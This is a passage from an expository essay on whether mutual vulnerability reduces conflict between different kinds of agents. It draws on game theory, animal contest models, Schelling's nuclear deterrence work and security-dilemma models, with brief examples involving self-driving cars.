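# Does Mutual Vulnerability Reduce Conflict Between Different Kinds of Agents?

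## What it means to be vulnerable, and the games used to study it

Two agents are mutually vulnerable when each can make the other lose something it values. An agent is anything that chooses between courses of action in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, animal, firm, state or machine. Researchers who study war, trade, biology and, more recently, artificial intelligence have asked whether mutual vulnerability makes agents less likely to attack or cheat each other. The question is harder to answer when the two agents have little in common.

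A self-driving car and a car driven by a human are mutually vulnerable when they reach a junction together and each would rather go first. If both go, they collide. The human may die, and the company running the self-driving car loses a vehicle and probably a good deal of public trust. Both sides therefore have reason to be careful, and most of the time nobody crashes, but they need not be equally careful. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) reports that self-driving cars which performed well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even when those drivers only inched forward at an intersection. A driver who inches forward is counting on the machine to stop, so the risk of a crash can prevent one and still let one party take advantage of the other.

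### Exposure, weakness and feeling

Formosa's *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics* treats vulnerability as a three-part relation: x is susceptible to some harm y, which z inflicts. A vase is vulnerable to breaking, a species to extinction through hunting, an outdoor concert to rain. An ordinary rock isn't vulnerable, because nothing that happens to it counts as bad for it. The cases relevant to conflict are those in which x and z are both agents. In these cases, an agent's vulnerability, or exposure, is the extent to which another agent can make it lose something it values.

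Philosophers also use "vulnerability" for a condition that all human beings share. A review of the collection *Vulnerability* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts this use, which it associates with Judith Butler, with Robert Goodin's, in which particular people are susceptible to particular harms by others. Goodin's sense is more useful here because a condition that everybody shares cannot explain why one pair of agents fights and another doesn't.

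Goodin, though, ties vulnerability to dependence, where x relies on z for something and is harmed by not getting it. Formosa finds this too narrow, since people are also vulnerable to those who might simply attack them. Both kinds of loss belong in the definition. The end of a benefit counts as a loss because a partner who can leave can hurt you by as much as the partnership is worth to you. The idea is old. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, finds it in a seventeenth-century remark about depending on foreign countries for hemp, and again in the work of the economist Albert Hirschman, who treats a country's gain from trade and the impoverishment it would suffer if trade stopped as the same quantity.

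A strong agent can still be vulnerable, because vulnerability depends on what others can do to it. The United States and the Soviet Union were the strongest military powers of their time, and each could destroy the other. *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012) classes that threat, like trade, as a form of interdependence, and doesn't limit the term to relationships that benefit both sides. The volume of dealings between agents also doesn't determine how vulnerable they are. A country that imports all its oil depends more on its suppliers than one that spends the same amount on imported furs, jewelry and perfume.

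An agent can also be vulnerable without being able to feel. A firm feels nothing when a supplier cuts it off, but it loses sales, and its managers will make some effort to avoid that. Someone deciding whom to protect may have good reason to reserve the word "vulnerable" for beings that can suffer. Predicting conflict, however, depends on whether the prospect of a loss changes what the agent does.

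### Four features of a loss

Vulnerability to a loss restrains an agent only if the loss follows from defecting, that is, from taking an advantage at the other's expense by cheating or attacking. If the loss comes regardless, the agent may as well defect. A condemned man is in this position with his hangman. Goodin thought it odd to call the man merely vulnerable to the hangman, because the harm is inevitable. Formosa rightly replies that he is still vulnerable. But his vulnerability gives him no reason to behave well, since he will hang whatever he does.

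Exposure can also be unequal. Keohane and Nye argue that unequal dependence is a source of power, because the less dependent side would lose less if the relationship changed and can therefore threaten to change it. They add that this advantage is only potential, and that much of it is lost in actual bargaining. Between agents of different kinds, it may not even be clear what "equal" means, since there is no obvious way to compare a driver's life with a company's car. But one can still ask, for each agent separately, whether it would lose more than it would gain by defecting.

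An agent that doesn't know what another could do to it has no reason to hold back. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, for example, the Soviets build a doomsday machine to deter attack but delay announcing it. Often it isn't enough for each side to know the facts. Each may also need to know that the other knows them, and so on. When this holds to a sufficiently high level, the fact is common knowledge. Eye contact is one of the shortcuts to common knowledge that people seem to have, according to Dafoe and colleagues, but a driver at a junction cannot make eye contact with a computer.

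Finally, a threat is weak if the target can soon repair the loss. Keohane and Nye call a country *sensitive* to an outside event if the event harms it before it changes its policies, and *vulnerable* only to the harm that remains after it has adjusted, which is a narrower use of the word than the one above. Two countries might each import 35 percent of their petroleum and suffer equally on the day the price jumps. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other has none, they will be in very different positions a few years later.

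### How agents differ in kind

Agents are of different kinds when they differ in what counts as a loss for them, how others can harm them, or how they can harm others. The boundaries between kinds are loose. Dafoe and colleagues note that even among humans, children cooperate differently from adults, and people in the eastern United States cooperate differently from people in Peruvian communities. They expect larger differences between people and machines, since machines may exchange information faster, follow the principles of rational choice more closely, and find solutions nobody intended.

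Several differences between agents directly affect how exposed they are to harm. The most obvious is what they value, since withholding food is a serious threat to a dog but not to a company. Another is whether anyone can copy or restore the agent. Destroying a program that has a backup may erase only what happened since the last save, while killing a person is permanent. Length of life matters because an agent can lose its future dealings with a partner, and an animal that lives for a single season has few of those. Some agents also cannot retaliate effectively. A laboratory mouse can bite, but it cannot do anything to the researchers that would make them change their plans.

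### Three games

Game theorists study these situations with small payoff tables. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and each receives one of four payoffs. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect.

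The players' payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma don't need a common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for the dilemma compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs. This helps when the agents are of different kinds, because a payoff of 1 doesn't have to be worth the same to a person as to a firm.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Players who reach one tend to stay there, even if both would prefer another outcome.

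The payoffs below come from Dafoe and colleagues. In all three games R is 1 and P is 0, and only T and S change. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a version closer to ordinary trade. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each would most like to have both caps, and each must decide whether to hand theirs over. Bill does better by keeping his cap whether Rose hands hers over (a payoff of 1.5 rather than 1) or keeps it (0 rather than −0.5). The same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps, though both would have been happier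 swapping.

Temptation makes peace hard here. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, and a player who trusts and is cheated ends up worse off than if nobody had trusted anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of disarmament in a lawless world, where a lone holdout can subjugate everyone who has disarmed.

Exposure can remove the incentive to defect when the loss depends on what a player does. If whoever defects against a cooperator loses a further 0.6 because the victim can hit back, T drops from 1.5 to 0.9. That is below R, so a player facing a cooperator now does better by cooperating. If both players instead lose 0.6 whatever they do, every payoff falls by the same amount and defecting is still the better choice, as in the condemned man's situation.

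It also matters that the extra loss falls on both players. If it fell only on Rose, she would rather swap than cheat, but Bill would still rather cheat. If she knew this, she would keep her cap to avoid ending up with none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, and it requires only one player who is tempted to cheat.

Philosophers disagree about one argument for cooperating that doesn't rely on threats. If the other player thinks exactly as I do, we will presumably make the same choice, and I should prefer that we both cooperate. With the payoffs above, a player who reasons this way should cooperate whenever the chance that the other makes the same choice is above two thirds. Critics object that my choice doesn't cause the other player's, so I still get more by defecting, whatever the other has decided. Even if the argument is sound, it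 would be of little help to agents of different kinds, because a person has much less reason to expect a machine or a parasite to choose as she does than to expect it of a twin.

**Stag hunt**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave and catch a hare alone. Neither is tempted to betray a partner who stays, because the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) is higher than the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T). Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, and doubt about what the other will do can prevent peace. A hunter who waits for the stag alone gets −1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating makes sense only if the other hunter is more than about 55 percent likely to cooperate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version,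 the threshold is 75 percent. Talking helps, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best by hunting the stag.

**Chicken**

| | Swerve (cooperate) | Straight (defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve (cooperate) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Straight (defect) | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

This game matches the junction example. T is the best payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but now P is the worst, so a player who is sure the other will go straight should swerve. There are two equilibria in which one player yields and the other doesn't. Each player prefers the one where the other yields, which makes peace hard. Talking helps less than in the stag hunt because, as Dafoe and colleagues observe, a driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard.

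If the players have no way to settle who yields, there is a third equilibrium in which each goes straight half the time, and they crash in one encounter out of four. If a crash gives each player −10 instead of 0, each goes straight only once in 22 times. Crashes fall to about one encounter in 484, and both players do better on average (0.98 against 0.75). More exposure therefore helps, provided neither player can commit first. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other's only sensible choice is to swerve, and the worse the crash would be, the more safely the first driver can count on the other swerving.

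### Five views

Five views of mutual vulnerability differ on which losses agents face and how they respond to them. The first is that vulnerability deters attacks, because an agent that expects to lose more than it gains by attacking will hold back, especially if it will meet the other agent again. The second is that vulnerability causes first strikes, because an agent that fears an attack may do better to attack first. Some economists and political scientists hold a third view, that vulnerability helps when an agent offers it as a pledge, putting up something valuable that it will lose if it defects. Others object that a peace built on mutual vulnerability leaves the powerless unprotected, since nobody has anything to fear from them. On the fifth view, which concerns motives more than incentives, beings that can suffer harm come to care about what happens to others.

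## The case that agents who can hurt each other keep the peace

The idea that vulnerability deters attacks is plausible partly because even strong people are easy to kill. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), observes that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes thought that people this equal would fear and fight each other unless a government stopped them. Other writers have drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact.

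The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines people who have impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and who extract their food from the air. They would not need rules against violence and theft in the way we do. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, Hart points to real species whose shells make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. Humans have no such protection, so any group of humans that wants to survive has reason to forbid killing.

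Vulnerability alone doesn't explain why the strong should accept such a rule, so Hart adds that people are approximately equal. Nobody is powerful enough to dominate everyone else for long without help, so even the strong do better under mutual restraint than in a free-for-all. Hart also assumes that people are neither angels, who would need no rule against violence, nor devils, who wouldn't obey one because they would destroy others however much they harmed themselves.

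Approximate equality holds between individual humans, but often not between agents of different kinds. It can also fail between human groups. Hart acknowledged this, noting that a legal system might protect slave owners from each other and leave the slaves unprotected.

### Retaliation in a repeated game

Hart thought societies need organized punishment because some people will always break the rules while being protected by them. But two agents who expect to meet again can sometimes keep the peace without police.

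Suppose two players face the same prisoner's dilemma round after round, and each follows grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. How well this works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value a player puts on a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, 10 points in the next round are worth 9 points now. The discount factor can also represent the chance of a next round. A perfectly patient player who thinks the relationship has an even chance of ending after each round has a δ of 0.5.

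A player who always cooperates with a partner using grim trigger gets the reward R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player who defects gets the temptation payoff T once and the punishment payoff P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition

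δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what the player gains by cheating once. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the player then loses in every later round.

| T | R | P | Lowest δ at which cooperation can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | −5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Harsher retaliation lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. (For the game to remain a prisoner's dilemma, the sucker's payoff S must then be below −5.) Raising the reward for peace, R, from 3 to 4 also lowers the threshold, from 0.5 to 0.25, although neither player has become any better at hurting the other in a fight. A valuable partnership can thus partly substitute for the ability to do harm. In the last row P equals R, so a player who cheats loses nothing afterwards. With no threat to deter them, players who discount the future even slightly will cheat.

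Like the one-round dilemma, the formula needs no common scale, so one can calculate a threshold for a person and another for a company.

But each side has its own threshold, and cooperation requires both sides to meet theirs. Let T be 5, R be 3 and P be 1 for both players, and suppose one has a δ of 0.95 and the other a δ of 0.3. The impatient player will cheat at once, so the patient one, like Rose with her cap, has no reason to cooperate either. Making the patient player more vulnerable wouldn't help, since it was already willing to cooperate. If retaliation instead reduced the impatient player's P to −5, that player's threshold would fall to 0.2 and cooperation would become possible. Each side needs enough exposure to restrain it, but the two don't need equal amounts.

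The players also mustn't know which round is the last. In a known final round, there is no later cooperation to lose, so both defect. Knowing that, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Grim trigger is a crude strategy. If each round carries a one percent chance that somebody mistakes cooperation for defection, peace lasts 100 rounds on average and then never returns. Milder strategies can work too. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, two rounds of mutual defection followed by a return to peace deter a player whose δ is at least 0.62. If P is −5 instead, a single round of retaliation deters anyone whose δ is at least 0.25. Retaliation can therefore be brief if it is very damaging, which is useful when mistakes are likely.

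In these examples the victim has no reason to go easy on the cheat, since the best response to defection is to defect. Other punishments may leave the punisher worse off. Economists, including Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, study which outcomes players can sustain using only threats they would actually carry out. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) sets out "optimal penal codes", the most severe punishments that meet this condition. These codes prescribe a response to anyone who breaks the peace and to anyone who departs from a prescribed punishment, so a player who would prefer to let a cheat off has to consider what will happen to him if he does.

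### Restraint among fighting animals

Many animals fight with restraint, even though they have no courts and presumably don't calculate discount factors. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backward that two males have to kneel to fight.

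Biologists used to explain such behavior by saying that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) thought natural selection rarely worked for the good of the species, and asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal. They simulated contests on a computer. At each move an animal could use conventional tactics, use dangerous ones or retreat, and each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for being seriously injured.

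The two biologists compared five strategies, running 2,000 contests for each pairing. "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics, while "Mouse" never used them and fled from any opponent that did. "Retaliator" fought conventionally unless its opponent used dangerous tactics, and then it hit back. Hawks did well against Mice but averaged −19.5 points against each other, so in a population of Hawks, a Mouse did better than a Hawk. Retaliators averaged 29 points against each other, while a Hawk among Retaliators averaged −18.1.

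Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once most of the population follows it, no mutant with a different strategy has more offspring. But a Mouse among Retaliators does as well as they do, because they don't attack it. If Mice make up more than about 7 percent of the population, animals that occasionally test an opponent with a dangerous move do better than plain Retaliators.

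Biologists later developed a simpler model, the Hawk–Dove game, which has the same structure as chicken. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk fights for it, and a Dove gives way to a Hawk but shares the prize with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. The table shows the average payoff to the animal choosing the row.

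| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If the prize is worth more than the injury costs, it pays to be a Hawk whatever the others do, and everyone fights. A small amount of exposure therefore prevents no fights at all. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes the opposite case, where C is greater than V, as the normal one in nature. The population then settles into a mixture. If p is the share of Hawks, Hawks and Doves do equally well when

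p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which simplifies to p = V/C. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, half the population are Hawks. Raise the injury cost to 20 and only 10 percent are.

The rarer fights do less harm in total, even though each is five times as damaging. Two Hawks meet in a fraction p² of contests, so the expected damage per contest is p²C, or V²/C. It falls from 1 to 0.2, and the average payoff per animal rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Average payoffs also rise in chicken when a collision becomes more damaging.

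The mixture becomes unstable if the two contestants always come from different populations, such as two species competing for the same food. If the first species happens to fight a little more than the equilibrium share, members of the second do better by giving way. As more of them give way, fighting benefits the first species even more. Eventually one species consists of Hawks and the other of Doves, and the Hawks take every prize without a fight.

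Unequal vulnerability affects which side is likely to give way. Suppose the prize is worth 2 to both species, and an injury subtracts 4 from the payoff for a member of the first species and 20 for a member of the second. Members of the second species do better by giving way once more than 10 percent of the first are Hawks, while members of the first have reason to give way only when more than half of the second are Hawks. If both populations start with 30 percent Hawks, the less vulnerable species ends up with everything. The model thus supports the claim that mutual vulnerability reduces fighting between different kinds of agents, but the resulting peace can heavily favor the less vulnerable kind.

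Maynard Smith and Price also found that restraint broke down when they gave an animal the same penalty for retreating unhurt as for a serious injury. Hawk then became the best strategy. This would fit a species in which a male fights only once in his life and everything depends on winning, so he has nothing to save by retreating.

The other condition is harder to reconcile with the view that vulnerability brings peace. When the chance that a single dangerous move would cause serious injury rose from 10 percent to 90 percent, Hawk, the strategy of total war, became stable. An animal that struck first would usually disable its opponent before the opponent could hit back, so the threat of retaliation no longer deterred attacks.

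### Keeping the ability to retaliate

Nuclear strategists faced the same problem in the 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other, but a surprise attack might destroy the bombers and missiles the victim needed to retaliate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compares this to a gunfight in the Old West. Either man could kill the other with his revolver, but it wasn't certain that both would die, so it helped to shoot first. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first.

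Schelling concludes that a balance between two such enemies is stable only when neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, and each can use it to destroy the other's society, the situation is known as mutual assured destruction.

It follows, strangely, that governments should protect their weapons and leave their people exposed. Schelling writes that measures against surprise attack aim at "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people". He finds an air defense with a 50 percent chance of saving Chicago from a large nuclear bomb discouraging. But an equally imperfect defense of missile bases might be very useful, because enough missiles could survive to make an attack disastrous for the attacker. By the same reasoning, 200 bombers that are safe from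 attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving.

On this view, a weapon that can kill civilians but cannot hit enemy missiles is the less threatening kind, because its owner gains nothing by using it first. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, writes that "inhumane" weapons acquire virtue for this reason. *The Strategy of Conflict* takes this reasoning further and quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought deterrence might even call for "super-dirty bombs". Schelling compares the arrangement to the old practice of exchanging hostages, except that each side's hostages stay at home.

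Disarmament could also make matters worse. In Schelling's example, a country wants at least 100 missiles to survive a surprise attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles on the ground.

| Missiles the defender has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 1/2 | just over 200 |
| 400 | just over 3/4 | more than 800 |
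| 800 | just over 7/8 | more than 2,400 |

If a treaty allowed each side 200 missiles, a country that hid a few extra could push its enemy below the safe number. If the treaty allowed 800, the country would have to hide about 1,600 to do the same. Schelling calls this greatly simplified, and it depends on each missile carrying one warhead. With three warheads on each missile, an attacker could fire 2,400 warheads from the permitted 800 missiles, and the advantage of the higher limit would largely disappear.

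Missile submarines fit Schelling's argument best because they are hard to find and can still fire after an enemy attacks first. Schelling thought the United States had to keep looking for ways to detect Soviet submarines, in case the Soviets discovered a way to detect submarines, while hoping that no such method existed. In his view, the United States shouldn't even want to be the only country with invulnerable submarines, because if the Soviets feared losing their own missiles, they might attack first, and Americans would have to worry about that.

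According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, this reasoning arguably provided the intellectual basis for the 1972 treaty restricting missile defenses. Whether mutual vulnerability kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war is a separate question. A large arsenal also did not guarantee the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that Western journalists had greatly overestimated how hard a Soviet surprise attack would be and underestimated how complicated it would be to retaliate.

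### What retaliation has to be like

Retaliation deters only if the other side expects it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat is easy to believe because a victim who keeps cooperating with a cheat loses more. But a government whose cities are in ruins cannot undo the attack by retaliating, and killing millions of foreigners may bring it no benefit, so an enemy might doubt the threat.

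One common reply is that a country can commit itself in advance to retaliate, for example by giving submarine commanders their orders before a war. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* reports that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments. The other common reply is that a terrible threat can deter without being very believable. If an attacker would gain 1 from attacking and lose 100 from retaliation, even a 2 percent chance of retaliation makes the expected loss larger than the gain. Such a threat deters only an attacker who weighs small chances of disaster sensibly.

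The enemy must also know about the threat. Schelling wanted the enemy to know that a retaliatory force would survive, and to know that the force's owner knew this too. Otherwise the owner might lose confidence in its own deterrent and strike first. But it can be dangerous for the enemy to know too much, such as where to find the weapons. Hurricane winds once immobilized a very large part of the American B-36 bomber fleet, then the country's main means of retaliation. It was much better for the Soviets to know that such things occasionally happened than to know on which days the bombers couldn't fly.

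Finally, retaliation must depend on what the other side does. Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that coercion requires a bargain in which the target does better by complying than by refusing and suffering the penalty. A hangman has no such bargain to offer a condemned man, who will be hanged whatever he does. False alarms weaken deterrence because a country that may suffer retaliation without having attacked has less to gain from restraint. Uncertainty about who is responsible for an attack also weakens it. Schelling mentions a third party who arranges an incident to make two others fight. If this could easily work, each of the two would have less reason to expect that behaving well would keep it safe.

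### When the same threats support extortion

A threat that meets all these requirements can still serve a bad purpose. Schelling observes that racketeers use the power to hurt, and that the law uses it against criminals. An agent that can retaliate against attacks can also punish anyone who refuses its demands.

Repeated-game theory makes this objection precise. Abreu and his coauthors explain that, under folk theorems, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against the others' worst behavior. Benoît and Krishna (1996) call the set of possible outcomes "essentially unrestricted". The set includes permanent peace, but it also includes permanent war, because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting forever too.

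Extortion can also be an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let T be 5, R be 3, P be 1 and S be 0. An extortionist demands that his victim cooperate in every round while he defects in every second one, and he threatens to defect forever if she ever refuses. If she complies, she receives 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5, and he averages 4. She would prefer a fair peace, which gives her 3 per round, but permanent war gives her only 1, so she does best to give in if her discount factor δ is about 0.85 or higher.

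Lowering P to −5 and S to −6, as in the earlier example, makes retaliation harsher and reduces the victim's average to −1.5. She would have been better off in the milder war, but war would now give her −5 every round, so she still gives in. She also needs less patience than before, because a δ of 0.5 is now enough. Harsher retaliation therefore makes peace easier to sustain, but it also makes worse treatment possible.

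The victim could make the same demand of the extortionist, and folk theorems don't determine which of them would prevail or whether they would agree on a fair peace instead. The outcome depends on things outside the theorems, such as what each expects the other to accept. Agents of the same kind may have customs that settle this, which agents of different kinds may lack.

Schelling's career shows how easily the two uses of threats go together. In July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening West Berlin's position, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo about how the United States might use nuclear weapons there. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the memo recommended choosing targets for the message they would send to Soviet leaders, and discussed a possible demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, objected that the Soviets might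 answer three weapons with six, the Americans would then use twelve, and eventually somebody would launch a full first strike.

According to the essay, this advice conflicts with Schelling's work on making deterrence stable, largely because of American aims. The United States wanted to defend Western Europe against larger conventional forces as well as protect its own territory, and simply accepting mutual vulnerability would have made that much harder.

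## The case that mutual exposure causes first strikes

An agent that others can badly hurt may decide it is too dangerous to wait and see whether they will. Hobbes called this mistrust "diffidence". In his example, a man who plants, builds or settles on good land can expect others to join forces and take it from him, along with his life or liberty. The invaders then face the same danger from the next group. Hobbes concludes that there is "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation", by which he means overpowering others before they become a threat. So someone who wants nothing from his neighbors might still attack them to be safe.

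Schelling gives an example in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first in self-defense, because he thinks the householder is about to shoot or because he thinks the householder expects him to.

States can be in the same position. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) describes how many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do this could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary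 complained that it might let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring anyone closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half right, because the British often overlooked how exposed Germany was to their navy.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that international life would be worse if states were as easy to kill as people are. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble in Europe because, as an island, it would have time to respond once an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria was more exposed, with strong powers all around it, and might be in grave danger by then. Although British leaders rejected the idea, Austria claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal affairs, which made it a more threatening neighbor than Britain.

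### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling's first attempts to model a spiral of fear between two rational players failed. In such a spiral, a householder becomes a little more likely to shoot because a burglar might, which makes the burglar more likely to shoot, and so on.

In his numerical example, each player gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, −0.5 from suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each player also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20 percent on each side, deciding to hold back has an expected payoff of 0.64 and deciding to attack has one of 0.4, so both hold back. If one side's chance rises above 50 percent, the other does better by striking first, and since both know this, both attack. Deliberate attacks are either certain or don't happen at all, so there is no spiral.

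If an armed householder and an armed burglar are each more likely to shoot the more frightened they are, each man's fear makes the other's worse. Schelling found that even a calm government could get caught in the same cycle if it relied on an imperfect warning system. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss a real attack, but it makes the government more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and launch its own planes. If each side responds to danger by making its system more sensitive, each becomes more dangerous to the other. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement to use them would be hard to enforce, since neither side can observe how much evidence the other will demand in an emergency.

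Schelling concludes that a country may benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. In his analogy, two business partners who don't trust each other each keep a padlock on their joint vault, and if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

A country might even benefit from losing its own ability to attack by surprise. Suppose the enemy has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally. With the payoffs above, both sides attack and get 0. If the country couldn't attack by surprise, it would gain nothing by attacking and would hold back. Both sides would then do better on average.

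### Why a very small doubt can be enough

In Schelling's example, fear leads to war only if one side is more likely than not to attack irrationally. The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that two rational sides can go to war over a much smaller doubt (*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, 2008 working paper; revised version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2010).

In their model, two armed groups decide in each period whether to attack. Peace continues as long as neither does. Once anybody attacks, there is war, and each group receives a payoff that covers everything that happens from then on. Four values matter to each group:

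- **Π** is the value of lasting peace. If each period of peace is worth π, then Π = π/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor.
- **F** is the value of striking first against a peaceful opponent.
- **W** is the value of war when both sides attack at the same time.
- **S** is the value of suffering a surprise attack.

(This S is not the sucker's payoff of the earlier games, which covered a single round. It includes the whole war that follows.)

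Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that F > W > S. A group that is sure it will be attacked therefore does best by attacking too, so mutual attack is always an equilibrium. They ask when peace is also possible.

They distinguish two reasons to attack. The predatory incentive, F − Π, is what a group gains by attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive incentive, W − S, is what it gains by attacking an opponent who is about to attack.

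If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, and each knows that the other knows, peace is possible whenever

Π ≥ F

W and S don't appear because neither group expects a surprise attack. The logic is the same as in grim trigger. When both sides acquire more weapons, war becomes more destructive and F falls, so peace always becomes easier to sustain.

Now suppose that each group makes its own private estimate of the value of peace. The estimates are very accurate, but not quite identical, so neither group can be completely sure how the situation looks to the other. The danger this creates is called strategic risk. When the two groups have the same payoffs, peace now requires

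Π − F > W − S

The gap between peace and a successful attack must be larger than the preemptive incentive. This remains true even as the errors in the estimates shrink toward zero, which is surprising because such a small doubt would seem not to matter.

Let F be 7, W be 3 and S be −1. A group that estimates the value of peace at less than 7 will attack whatever it expects the other to do. A group whose estimate is 7 or slightly higher would keep the peace if it could trust the other group to do the same. But the other group's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there's roughly an even chance that it is below 7, in which case the other group will attack. Staying peaceful is therefore worth about 3 (the average of 7 and −1), while attacking is worth 5 (the average of 7 and 3), so this group attacks as well.

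A group with a slightly higher estimate can work this out. It has to worry that the other group's estimate is just above 7, since a group with that estimate attacks. It faces the same even odds of being attacked, so it attacks too. The same reasoning applies to higher and higher estimates until, at 11, peace is worth enough to risk an even chance of attack. At that point, staying peaceful and attacking are both worth 5. More accurate estimates make the steps smaller and more numerous, but the reasoning still stops at 11. If peace is really worth 10, both groups attack, although both know that even a successful surprise attack is worth only 7.

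The table compares three kinds of weapons when Π is 10. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | Π − F | W − S | Result with a slight doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Peace possible |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | War |
| Very destructive | −20 | −30 | −32 | 30 | 2 | Peace possible |

With complete information, peace would be possible in all three cases. Attacking yields less with medium weapons than with light ones (F falls from 8 to 7), but medium weapons still cause war because being caught unprepared is much worse with them.

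The cases also differ in how much doubt a group can tolerate before it attacks. With light weapons, a group stays peaceful unless it thinks an attack is more than 67 percent likely. This threshold drops to 43 percent with medium weapons and rises to 94 percent with very destructive ones. Peace survives a slight difference in estimates only if the threshold is above 50 percent. The hunters in the earlier stag hunt each needed about 55 percent confidence in the other, so they could tolerate only about 45 percent doubt and would go after hares if their estimates differed slightly.

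Common knowledge would make peace easier here, even if nobody learned anything new about the value of peace. Agents of different kinds may find common knowledge harder to establish, so the stricter condition seems more likely to apply to them.

### Guns, nuclear weapons and unequal strength

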